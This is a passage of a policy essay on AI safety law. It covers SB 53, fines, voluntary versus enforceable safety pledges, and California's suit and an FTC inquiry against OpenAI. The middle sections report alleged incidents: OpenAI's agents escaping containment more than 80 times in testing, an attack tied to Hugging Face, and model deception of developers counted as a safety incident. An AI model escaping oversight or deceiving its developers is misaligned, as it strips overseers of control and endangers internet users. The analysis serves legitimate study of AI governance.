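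Anthropic's case suggests, but does not show, that binding force makes companies promise less. OpenAI also has a governance framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework, and Google refused to add fact-checks as the EU's disinformation code was about to gain legal force. Each company may have had other reasons, and nobody can observe what it would have promised without the law. The incentive to promise less is still real. A developer might promise outside testing before every release but expect to skip it once in ten releases. Skipping it under a voluntary pledge would draw some criticism, but once the promise is enforceable, the developer's lawyers will want to add "where appropriate". If the company still tests nine models in ten, the public has lost only a means of complaint, but if testing becomes rarer, the law has made things worse.

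The obvious remedy is for someone other than the signatories to set the minimum. Gallagher compares AI with American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under the supervision of the federal securities regulator. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, thinks SB 53 is stronger for not being prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that officials should not write the technical details, and favours a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods. The accounting comparison slightly overstates the case for outside standards, because accountants had money as a common unit and many decades to agree on how to count it.

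### What California and the FTC are relying on

California could sue OpenAI without SB 53. The complaint's title page cites two older statutes, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the first part of the case as accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims.

That part does rest on the company's own words. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in test environments secure enough to hold the models. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Claims about present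 practice like these assurances are the easiest to test, because the state can compare them with OpenAI's logs without deciding what level of risk is intolerable.

The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so a developer with no safety framework could face the same claim. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet, and asks the court to order the company to remove the danger.

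SB 53 would have been awkward to apply to the attack. Under its main definition, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only under several conditions. Amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually caused harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. These limits may be one reason for using older laws. The state could still rely on SB 53, though, because California's unfair competition law also covers business conduct that breaks another statute.

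The state also had a binding agreement to work with. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, notes that OpenAI signed it with Bonta in 2025, when the company needed approval for its restructuring. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model. Bonta got enforceable promises because OpenAI wanted something only officials could grant, an advantage that drafters of voluntary pledges seldom have.

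The federal inquiry is at an earlier stage. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and also covers safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). A request for documents is not an accusation, so the inquiry does not yet rest on any particular promise. But the request for marketing materials alongside incident records suggests the agency may compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

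### A million dollars, or 26 minutes

Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in spring 2026, and it has probably grown since. The highest fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the company would take in every 26 minutes at that rate. In the earlier invented example, where a new model would earn $4 million a day more than its predecessor, the fine would cost as much as delaying the release by six hours.

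Californian legislators had considered much larger sums. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. The first fine could have reached $50 million for a model that cost $500 million to train. The EU's 3% comes to $600 million for a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion.

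A developer may face larger penalties under California's older consumer law than under its AI law, SB 53. The older law's maximum is $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication separately. In a case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation. A developer that repeated a false safety claim to hundreds of thousands of customers could face a similar penalty, whereas breaking the framework itself might count as one violation of SB 53.

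A court order could hurt a company more than any of these fines. California is also asking for an injunction against OpenAI. If a judge barred certain experiments until the company had better containment, that would impose the kind of delay that OpenAI's own framework was supposed to trigger.
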